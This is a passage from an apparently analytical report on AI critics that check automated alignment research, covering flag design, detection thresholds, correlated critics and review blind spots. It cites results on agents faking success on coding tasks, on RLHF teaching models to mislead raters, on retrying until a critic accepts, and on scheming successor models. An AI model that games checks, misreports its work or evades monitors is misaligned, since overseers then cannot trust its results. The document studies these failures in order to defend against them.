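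A reviewer's place in the pipeline also limits what it can object to. In *AutoResearch*, a simulated reviewer reads the draft before the system runs the code, so its objections at that point cannot be based on the results.

Gates make most sense for faults that a fixed test or a re-run can settle, because the agent can then show that a false alarm is false. For example, the astrophysics pipeline tests whether code gives the same result when its input is split up or combined, and whether its results agree with those of trusted routines. An adviser is safer for questions that depend more on judgement, such as whether a baseline is strong enough, as long as the agent has to answer each point.

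Fujimura's agents adopted 89 of the critic's 119 points at least in part, and had to give a reason for each one they rejected. They mostly turned down references they had not read in full and suggestions about questions they had already ruled out. Nobody checked how many of the 30 rejected points were right, so it is unclear whether the agents were filtering out false alarms or ignoring real faults.

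### Whether the critic should read the agent's own account

The case reports suggest that reading a research agent's write-up can lead a reviewer to drop its doubts. But a critic needs to know what the agent intended to do to tell whether the code departs from it. Several systems therefore withhold only the parts most likely to sway the critic.

Fujimura's early critic received the candidate questions with outlines of the methods and the closest earlier work, but not the agent's scores or the question it favoured. Before checking anything, the late reviewer had to write down what it expected, based only on the title and the research question. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes that the agent reproducing a result should get the code and a description of the algorithm, but never the reported numbers, so that it cannot copy them.

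A critic of the honesty project could likewise read the plan, the code and the raw answers first, write down its own conclusions about the results, and only then open the draft. It would see that "I don't know" answers had been labelled as honest before it read that honesty had risen by 12 points. The precaution is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of cases. A proper test would have one model review the same projects with and without the agent's account.

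A fresh critic can still share the agent's blind spots if both run on the same model. *CrossAudit* (2026) points out that the critic and the creator usually come from the same model family, and proposes an audit by another company's model. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents that proposed methods and the monitor that checked their code for banned data both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), some systems in regulated fields use fixed rules because an agent that critiques its own work has the same blind spots it had when doing the work.

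### What a flag should contain

A critic's output has to let someone else quickly check whether a flag is right. The table shows a record that would do this, filled in for the faulty scoring script.

| Field | Example | How it helps to discard a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted location | The line of the scoring script that labels "I don't know" as honest | If the line is not in the file, the flag can go at once |
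| Claim at issue | "The method makes the model more honest" | A flag that affects no claim can wait |
| Evidence | The critic sampled 20 of the answers behind the rise, and all were "I don't know" | The reader can look at the same 20 answers |
| Severity | High: the main result could disappear | Trivial flags do not take time from serious ones |
| Confidence | 90% | A later step can test doubtful flags before anyone acts on them |
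| Check that would settle it | Rescore both copies, and count "I don't know" as honest only where the model does not know the answer | If the 12-point gap remains, the flag was wrong |
| Not examined | The training script and the logs of the other seeds | If the critic reports that something is missing, it may be in one of these files |

The last field also limits what a reader can conclude from a lack of flags. If the critic never opened the training script, the lack of flags on it is no evidence that the script is correct. The confidence field is useful only if the critic is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, which the laboratory would have to measure.

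Existing systems use parts of this record. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a tool that reads a draft together with its code and data and checks each claim separately, since an overall verdict can let unsupported statements through. The tool also turns the paper's claims into a prioritized list of experiments to re-run, but re-runs them only if the author agrees, because doing so is expensive. Fujimura's late-stage reviewer sorted its 40 findings by severity into one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor, which makes it easy to see what to fix first.

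The record also needs to distinguish false claims from claims the critic could not verify. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* tries to trace each number in a paper to its source. When it certified a number, it was usually right, but most of the numbers it could not certify were traceable too. If it had reported all of those as errors, most of its flags would have been false alarms.

If the critic records how severe each fault is, a pipeline can apply a fixed rule, such as blocking any paper with an open high-severity flag. Without such a rule, the critic may find a fault and still let the paper through. *Agon* cites an experiment, BadScientist, in which AI reviewers judged papers with fabricated data. Adding an integrity check raised the acceptance rate from 37% to 58%, because reviewers flagged the fabrication and still recommended acceptance.

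The full set of seven fields is still a proposal. A useful test would measure whether readers reject more false alarms with the full record than with an ordinary written review, and whether they also wrongly reject more real faults.

### Hobbhahn's case for building such pipelines

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that people should start building automated safety pipelines before AI systems can do the research alone. The post, from April 2025 or earlier, distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI systems carry out a process that people designed, from research automation, in which they also come up with the ideas. Hobbhahn doubted that the models of the time were capable of research automation. Systems such as Fujimura's now choose their own questions and finish papers, although AI reviewers rate those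 papers at or near workshop level.

A set of critics with fixed inputs and outputs is pipeline automation in this sense. People decide what each critic checks, and the model does the checking. Hobbhahn writes that, ideally, a developer could plug a new model into such a pipeline as soon as it came out, and safety would improve immediately.

The post's main example is a new model that will monitor another AI system. Before the model arrives, the developer prepares tests for whether it would collude with that system and whether it hides its abilities. If it passes, it can start work. The same approach would suit critics. A laboratory could keep a set of old projects, some sound and some with known faults, and measure each new model's missed errors and false alarms on them before letting it act as a gate.

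Hobbhahn also expects automated researchers to produce thousands of proposals that people have little time to understand, and some agents to game whatever measure is used to choose among them. Hobbhahn therefore calls for metrics that are hard to game, and for people whose job is to work out how an agent might be cheating. A critic pipeline's list of faults to look for would then need regular updates. Hobbhahn also suggests writing up well-defined projects in advance. These write-ups would also give critics the statement of purpose they need.

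The post makes an argument and reports no experiments. One commenter hoped that nobody would be misled into thinking they can outsource the parts that are hard to check. In the honesty project, a re-run can settle a dispute about the scoring script, but no test can settle whether 500 factual questions measure honesty well. The study by Chen and colleagues is one of the closest to what Hobbhahn had in mind. They chose problems that have public benchmarks and warn that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise.

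## Theory: what missed errors and false alarms cost a pipeline

After a laboratory decides where to put its critics, it must decide how readily each one should flag a fault. A critic that does so on very weak evidence misses few faults but holds up a lot of sound work. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much harm missed faults and false alarms do.

### One critic and a thousand results

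Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 results, 100 of them faulty. The laboratory can run its critic at a lenient setting, which catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound results, or a strict setting, which catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 30% of sound results. The last two columns show the same calculation for a pipeline with 10 faulty results in 1,000.

| | Lenient, 100 faulty | Strict, 100 faulty | Lenient, 10 faulty | Strict, 10 faulty |
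|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 70 | 90 | 7 | 9 |
| Faults missed | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Sound results flagged | 90 | 270 | 99 | 297 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| Share of passed results that are faulty | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

With 100 faulty results, the strict setting catches 20 more faults and raises 180 more false alarms, or nine for each extra fault. It is worth using only if a missed fault does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. With 10 faulty results and an equally good critic, the same change catches two more faults and raises 198 more false alarms, so a missed fault would have to do more than 99 times as much harm.

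The base rate and the two costs can be combined into one number. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best setting depends only on the ratio

(share of faulty work × cost of a missed error) / (share of sound work × cost of a false alarm).

This ratio is 1 at both break-even points above. If a laboratory's agents improve until they make a tenth as many faults, it should therefore make its critics more lenient, unless the remaining faults are each about ten times as harmful.

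### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose a critic can estimate the probability p that a result is faulty. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed error. If the critic flags the result, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the result is sound. If the critic passes it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

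which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the critic should flag anything more likely to be faulty than sound. If a missed error is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging drops to a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of a fault, so the critic should flag even a result with an estimated 97% chance of being sound. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank, which can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan's version of the rule also includes losses from correct decisions, such as the work of repairing a real fault.

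The next table applies the 50-to-1 ratio to the 1,000 results. It counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed error as 50.

| Policy | Total cost, 100 faulty | Total cost, 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 5,000 | 500 |
| Lenient critic | 1,590 | 249 |
| Strict critic | 770 | 347 |
| Flag everything | 900 | 990 |

With 100 faulty results, the lenient critic does worse than a rule that flags everything. In that case, 3.6% of the results it passes are faulty, which is above the 2% threshold, so even those need another check. With 10 faulty results, the lenient critic is the best option.

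The rule works only if the critic's probabilities are right for the pipeline in which it runs. Suppose someone calibrates a critic on a test set in which half the papers contain planted errors, and the critic gives a paper a 90% probability of being faulty. Elkan's formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate lowers that 90% to 50% in a pipeline where 10% of the work is faulty, and to 8% where 1% is faulty. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, which would be untrue if planted errors were easier to spot than the errors agents make themselves.

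### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Each threshold gives a critic one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs for every threshold produces the critic's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The lenient and strict settings are two points on the same curve.

In a standard textbook model, the critic gives each result a suspicion score. The scores of sound and faulty results follow two bell curves of equal width, with faulty results scoring higher on average. The further apart the curves are, the better the critic.

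| False-alarm rate | Detection, this critic | Detection, a better critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 59% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% | 99% |

Each step down the table adds less detection for each additional false alarm. Raising this critic's false alarm rate from 0% to 10% increases detection by 70 points, while raising it from 30% to 50% adds only six. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while the extra faults caught outweigh the extra false alarms. The better critic can detect 90% of faults with a third as many false alarms, which the weaker one can't match at any threshold.

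Both kinds of change appear in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), which tested whether models notice when a legal citation does not support its claim. In the hardest cases, Verma had changed only the page number. A stricter prompt raised GPT-4.1's detection rate on court opinions from 38% to 66%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 11% to 23%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length produced a better curve, with detection rising from 49% to 60% while false alarms fell slightly, from 16% to 13%.

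A new prompt can also do some of both. With the same stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate rose by 15 points while its false alarm rate rose by one. Before the change, its detection rate was 36.5% and its false alarm rate was 4.1%, or about nine points of detection for each point of false alarms. Each additional point of false alarms normally adds less detection along a curve, so the prompt probably improved the curve for this model.

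For a critic that writes free text and has no visible threshold, the length of its critique has a similar effect. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. They could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT, but did not know which balance would be best for its users.

### The costs of each mistake

A missed error does most of its damage in later work. Suppose a safety assessment relies on ten results, and faults occur independently. If one result in ten is faulty and nobody checks them, the assessment has a 65% chance of containing at least one faulty result. That chance falls to 30% if all ten have passed the lenient critic, and to 15% if they have passed the strict one. In practice, results that share code or data tend to be wrong together. More assessments are then free of faults than if faults were independent,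 but an assessment that contains one faulty result is likely to contain several that support one another.

A miss can also create false confidence. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people who searched for rare cancers with software that marks suspicious areas relied on it too much, looking less carefully where it had marked nothing. A researcher who knows a critic has passed a paper may likewise skip a check that would have found the error. If so, a critic that misses an error could do more harm than having no critic.

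False alarms waste time and computing power, and sometimes cause a true finding to be discarded. If a reader needs half an hour to settle each flag, the lenient critic's 160 flags on the less reliable pipeline take 80 hours, a little over an hour for each fault found. On the more reliable pipeline, its 106 flags take 53 hours and reveal seven faults, about seven and a half hours each. The reader can also misjudge a flag. The false alarms in *Theorist Toolbox* included mismatched conventions and demands for needless generality. A human had to sort these from the real faults, and nobody measured how reliable the sorting was.

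A false alarm at a gate may force the agent to repeat a run or abandon the result. Unusual methods and surprising findings will probably trigger more false alarms than routine ones, because they look more like mistakes. A gate with many false alarms could therefore make a pipeline's output smaller and more conventional.

People may also start to ignore alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers of safety systems set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators respond more slowly or less often, a pattern known as the cry wolf phenomenon. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and staff sometimes silence or disable them.

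In this way, false alarms lead to missed errors. A critic's effective detection rate, the share of faults that somebody acts on, is its detection rate multiplied by the share of its correct flags that readers heed. If the strict critic's false alarms led readers to ignore a quarter of its flags at random, its effective detection rate would fall from 90% to 68%. The lenient critic would do better, at 70%, if readers heeded all of its flags.

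How strongly people react to false alarms is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and it cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance was about the same at different false-alarm rates. A driver has only moments to respond, whereas someone reading a critic's flag can examine the evidence. Readers should therefore lose less trust in flags that are quick to verify.

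### Several critics

Suppose a laboratory uses three critics, each of which misses 30% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound results. If their mistakes are independent and any one flag counts, a fault gets through only when all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But a sound result passes only if all three accept it, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For n critics with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

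combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − d)^n

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

In a majority vote among three critics, at least two have to flag a result. The combined detection rate is then 3d² − 2d³, and the combined false-alarm rate is 3f² − 2f³.

The table compares these rules when mistakes are independent and when they are correlated. The correlated columns use a model from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026). They assume that any two critics' verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 on faulty work and 0.3 on sound work.

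| Rule | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three flags | 2.7% | 27% | 9.5% | 21% |
| At least two of three flag | 22% | 2.8% | 27% | 7.3% |
| All three flag | 66% | 0.1% | 54% | 1.9% |

A majority vote among independent critics misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms than a single critic, but only if each critic catches more than half of the errors. If each of three critics caught only 40%, a majority vote would catch 35%, because at least two would have to catch the same error. For subtle errors that most critics overlook, a majority vote discards correct flags, so it is better to count a flag from any one critic.

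Correlation between critics removes much of the benefit. In Han's model, some faults are harder for every critic to detect, so the faults one critic misses are disproportionately the hard ones. With the numbers above, the first critic misses 30% of all faults, the second misses 51% of what the first let through, and the third misses 62% of what is left. Han also calculates that if half of the answers are wrong at the start and ten such checks all accept an answer, about six per million accepted answers would be wrong if the checks were independent, compared with 1.8% when they are correlated.

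More gates can even lower the share of sound work among the results that pass. Critics may regularly reject certain sound results, such as correct code written in an unfamiliar style. In one of Han's examples, gates accept sound work more than twice as often as faulty work on average, but the share of sound work still starts to fall after a certain number of gates. The faulty results left by then are the few that nearly always pass, so each further gate removes sound results faster than faulty ones.

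A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much information a panel contains. If k critics' mistakes have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent critics. At a correlation of 0.3, three critics are worth 1.9. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula on nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found them worth about 2.2 independent votes. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a different panel of ten at 3.5. Neither panel examined research, so the correlation between research critics could be higher or lower.

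Han recommends varying the critics' model family, the evidence they see or the tools they use, instead of adding more critics of the same kind. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, so using different developers is clearly not enough to make critics differ. Having a critic rerun the code or read the raw logs seems more promising because it gives that critic information the others lack.

Critics can also work in sequence, with a sensitive one that raises many flags and a more precise one that checks them. If the strict critic goes first, and the second confirms 95% of its correct flags and 20% of its false ones, together they catch 86% of faults and wrongly flag 6% of sound results. But the second critic has to judge each flag separately. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) examines security tools that merge many detections into a few alerts before a language model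 reviews them. When the model rejects a merged alert because it contains a false detection, any real detections in the group are discarded too.

### Trying again until the critic accepts

A research agent can often submit its work more than once. If a critic catches a given fault with probability d each time and its verdicts are independent, the fault gets past it at least once in n attempts with probability

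1 − d^n.

A critic that detects a fault 70% of the time on each attempt has an 83% chance of letting it through within five attempts. With 90% detection, the chance is still 41%, and keeping it below 5% requires about 99% detection. A sound result that faces a 10% false-alarm rate is almost certain to pass within five attempts. Resubmission therefore makes the critic more lenient in practice, even though its threshold hasn't changed.

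Real verdicts on the same work are rarely independent. With Han's correlation of 0.3, the fault would pass within five attempts 64% of the time. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) points out that a deterministic checker, which always gives the same verdict on the same input, provides no new information when rerun. An agent could not get a fault past such a checker by resubmitting the same work, but it could reword the work until the checker accepts it. Agents that learn from each rejection might also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

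The agent may also start afresh after each rejection and continue until an attempt is accepted. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let B be the probability that an attempt is both faulty and accepted, and S the probability that an attempt is accepted, whether or not it is faulty. The accepted result is then faulty with probability B / S, and the agent needs 1 / S attempts on average.

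Suppose the lenient critic checks a routine task on which 10% of attempts are faulty. Then B is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and S is 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84, so about 3.6% of accepted results are faulty. If the task is so hard that 90% of attempts are faulty, B becomes 0.27 and S becomes 0.36, so 75% of accepted results are faulty. With a single attempt per task, the critic would let a faulty result through on 27% of these hard tasks and stop the work on most of the others. With unlimited attempts, every task ends in an accepted result, so the share of tasks that end in a faulty result rises to 75%.

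Open-ended research may be closer to the hard task than to the routine one. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of AI discovery, likewise concludes that checking effort should increase as invalid results accumulate or genuine discoveries become rare. A pipeline can also limit attempts, show the critic its earlier flags, and report how many attempts preceded the accepted one.

### Which steps need a sensitive critic

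The threshold rule applies at each step of the pipeline, but the harm from missed errors and from false alarms changes from step to step. A sensitive critic has a low threshold, so it raises more false alarms than a precise critic, which flags only what is probably wrong.

| Step | A missed error costs | A false alarm costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A whole project of little value | Some rethinking, or a good idea if the critic is a gate | Sensitive as an adviser, precise as a gate |
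| Literature | Later work built on a false premise | Looking up a passage | Sensitive |
| Experimental design | All the runs | Answering an objection, or adding a control | Sensitive, unless the control is expensive |
| Code | Wrong numbers that look normal in the paper | Reading a few lines or running a test | Sensitive |
| Runs | Missing or selected data | Stopping or repeating a run | Precise for stopping a run, sensitive for comparing logs afterwards |
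| Analysis | A wrong conclusion | A recalculation, or new runs | Sensitive if a recalculation can settle the matter |
| Write-up | A misleading claim in circulation | A reader's time, or a needless caveat | Precise for flags that go to people |
| Combination | A wrong decision about a model's release | Expert time and a delay | Sensitive, with a second check of each flag |

Suppose that answering a flag on the honesty project's plan uses $20 of the agent's time, while a missed flaw would waste $2,000 of runs. The critic should then flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being a real fault. Now suppose that, after the results are in, a missed error would cost $10,000 in misguided later work. The threshold is 17% if settling a flag requires repeating all the runs for $2,000, but 0.2% if the agent can settle it by rescoring the saved answers for $20. A critic may therefore need different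 thresholds for different kinds of flag at the same step.

Earlier checks also lower the base rate of faults for later ones. After the lenient critic has removed 70 of 100 faulty results and 90 sound ones, 30 of the remaining 840 are faulty. A second, independent critic with the same rates would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag 81 sound results, so 21% of its flags would be right, compared with 44% for the first critic. If the two critics tended to miss the same faults, the second critic's percentage would be even lower. This is another reason to favor precision at the write-up, where people are more likely to read the flags.

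The burden of false alarms depends on who has to deal with them, as a dispute among Linux kernel developers shows. *The role of LLMs in patch review* (Alden, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to answer feedback from an AI reviewer called Sashiko. Other maintainers objected. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this counted whole reviews, so the rate for individual comments was lower. If every review had three comments and each successful review identified a single real bug, only 20% of the comments would be right.

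In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on Alden's article, the developer pbonzini (2026) considered the reports worth reading for authors of complex changes but not yet ready for maintainers. That fits the cost rule. An author knows the code and can often dismiss a false alarm quickly, while a maintainer receives flags from many authors and has less time for each. In a research pipeline, the agent that did the work is in the author's position and can answer a long list of doubtful flags with little effort. It also has an incentive to dismiss them, so another critic should check its answers to the serious flags.

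The advice about people's time doesn't apply to the combination step. A laboratory decides whether to release a model far less often than it produces papers, so its experts have only a limited number of flags to investigate even if the false-alarm rate is high. There may be no later check to catch what the critic misses, and any faulty result that the earlier steps missed can affect the decision.

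## Theory: why the remaining errors may be the ones no checker sees

The faults that survive checking are unlikely to be random. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argue that they will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at finding. A laboratory could make up for random misses by adding checks, but this may work less well for faults that reviewers tend to miss. A developer could then release a dangerous model because the research behind it had passed every check.

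The argument is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each of which does much of the research on whether its successor is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so the errors don't come from sabotage. In most fields, later studies or practical failures expose mistakes. Here, a practical failure could be the release of a dangerous model, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

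Bowkis and colleagues write about review in general and mostly have human reviewers in mind. The table applies their premises to a critic model.

| Premise | Does it hold for a critic? | Support for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| People systematically misjudge some research questions | Yes, if human judgements trained or tested the critic | Examples from the history of science |
| Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers overlook | Yes, if the agent learns from the critic's verdicts | Experiments with human feedback, one of them disputed |
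| AI mistakes may not resemble human ones | Unclear, because a critic might recognise them or share them | A few examples |
| Shared weights and data make AI systems wrong together | Yes, and probably more than for human reviewers | Experiments, mostly on simpler tasks than research |
| Large volumes of research are harder to check | Not for single papers, but yes for the links between them | Argument |
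| People may be unable to follow some arguments | A critic might follow them, but people could not check the critic | Argument about future systems |

### Questions that people judge badly

Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. Others do not, but people still judge them well. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though nobody can fully specify the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. In the honesty project, judging whether 500 factual questions reveal anything about the honesty of a much more capable model is probably such a task.

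Their main example of collective misjudgement is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until experiments and a new theory forced them to give it up. This shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but not how often they are.

A critic can inherit such misjudgements from the people who train and test it. Suppose reviewers routinely accept factual questions as a measure of honesty. A critic that learns to predict their objections will not object either, and a test that compares its flags with their reviews will score this as correct. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever plants an error knows it is there. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, and a debatable choice of measure is hard to plant as a definite error.

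### What training for approval leaves behind

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. If raters overlook certain errors, the training does nothing to remove them and may encourage them. The same can happen with errors a critic misses when the critic provides the reward.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results that contain 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones. A critic catches 96% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the agent to pass the critic.

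| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | Faults that pass the critic | Critic's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 42 | 58% |
| After training, most obvious faults disappear | 5 | 50 | 40 | 27% |
| The same, but ten obvious faults become subtle | 5 | 60 | 48 | 26% |

In the second row, training nearly halves the number of errors but hardly changes how many the critic misses. In the third, the agent makes about a third fewer errors than before training, but the number the critic misses goes up. A detection rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards, even though the critic hasn't changed.

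The experimental evidence for this premise is mixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after RLHF, people's error rate in judging a model's answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts review of the study's code, found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to game. When the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

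*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and paltering (statements that are true but misleading). Approval can therefore rise without a matching rise in accuracy, but nobody has shown how large this effect is for research papers.

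Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results show that agents fake success, but not that the fakes are hard to detect, since the testers knew that any claim of success was false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

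An agent trained only on human approval may still make errors that a critic can find. A laboratory could preserve the critic's ability to find them by keeping one critic out of the agents' training and never showing them its verdicts. But the critic may still miss some errors because of how it was trained. CriticGPT learned from predictions of how people would rank critiques, so its training gave little reward for finding faults that those people tended to overlook.

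### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared ones

AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model. They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways no human reviewer would check. A critic model might notice such clues more easily than a person, but it might also treat the file name as normal, especially if it would have chosen the same one.

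There is more evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if they were more accurate. A laboratory that uses the best available model as its agent and the second best as its critic may therefore get two systems that make similar mistakes. Some of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

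Different types of checkers can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models built to make decisions, and had both score work against a rubric. The two types tended to be wrong on the same items. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid the over-literal reading that the decision model's developer had warned about. The study could not determine the cause. Shared training is one possibility, but the human raters also disagreed on some items, so some apparent errors may reflect doubtful labels.

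Researchers can correct for errors that judges share if they have enough trusted answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ignoring shared errors produced a spurious significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons. It recommends using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. But there is no such set for the questions that people judge badly.

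Research agents can also choose similar methods. When Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach. For power seeking, the figure was 95%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which can narrow human research too. But if a shared approach has a hidden flaw, every paper that uses it will have the same flaw.

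### More papers than anyone can compare

People may check carelessly when they have too many papers to check. A critic model does not have this problem, because a laboratory can run as many copies as it can afford. But the number of missed errors still grows with the amount of research.

The number of possible connections between papers grows even faster. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form almost 500,000. Comparing every pair would still not be enough, because a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

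They also expect that safety arguments about very advanced systems may use concepts that people cannot understand. A sufficiently capable critic might follow such an argument, but the laboratory would then have to trust the critic's judgment without being able to check it.

### Ten papers and one false assumption

The errors discussed so far are inside individual papers. Several papers can also be wrong for the same reason, like the ten honesty papers that shared a faulty scoring script. In Bowkis and colleagues' own example, ten papers provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

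Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that each paper is wrong if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 10%, a million times higher. Each paper can still have a 20% chance of being wrong, with half of that risk coming from the shared assumption. A critic that examines one paper at a time therefore has no way to tell the two situations apart.

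A critic that gets better at checking single papers can make the final estimate worse. Suppose it removes every fault except the shared assumption. Each paper now has a 10% chance of being wrong, and someone who treats the papers as independent would calculate the chance that all ten are wrong as 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. That estimate is about a thousand times lower than before, but the true chance is still 10%.

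A critic at the combination step can do better if it knows what to compare. Shared code and data are easy to list, but an assumption everybody takes for granted may not appear in any of the papers. The links between papers can also change. If the next agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem, though none has results yet. A network diagram with probabilities can show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. An agent could also design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, so that people have less to read. A second agent would test these studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone. Asking an agent to pick the most important papers would also shorten the reading list, but the assessment would depend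 on the agent's choice. They also propose red-teaming whole research programmes.

### Checking the process as well as the output

Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The essay distinguishes checking an output, such as a paper, from checking the process that produced it. For example, an employer's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee deliberately hid. The review may still be good enough if the employer has separate evidence that the employee is not hiding anything.

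For an AI system, such evidence could come from its behaviour on tasks with known answers or from tools that examine its internal workings. A laboratory could apply the same idea to critics by training one on easy faults, testing it on harder ones, and using the results to predict how it will do on faults that nobody can verify. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm the prediction for the cases that matter most, because that would require knowing the right answers.

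Carlsmith also expects much alignment research to be as checkable as ordinary science. Experiments can contradict a hypothesis, formal methods can establish whether a proof is correct, and people have a good record of judging both kinds of work. Their record is much weaker in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall strategy, where they can only think and argue. But AI agents that are good at experimental work could run many experiments on ways to check conceptual research, such as testing whether people make better judgements after two AI systems debate a question. Companies that want to automate biology or AI development also need good evaluation, so alignment researchers would not have to solve the whole problem themselves.

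This reply works best for single papers with testable claims. Carlsmith acknowledges that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Experiments could test the shared assumption behind the ten papers, but only after someone had noticed it. Carlsmith also leaves open how much debate and similar methods can help. A large team of untrained online workers would probably struggle to judge new research in string theory, even if AI systems debated it for them.

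### Letting a benchmark decide

Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues by choosing problems where they can use a benchmark, rather than a reader's judgement, to tell whether a method works. For each of ten alignment failures, their agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers hid another benchmark from the agents.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the visible benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Most of the gains held up in Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the replies. This is good evidence that agents can produce useful fixes without a person judging each paper.

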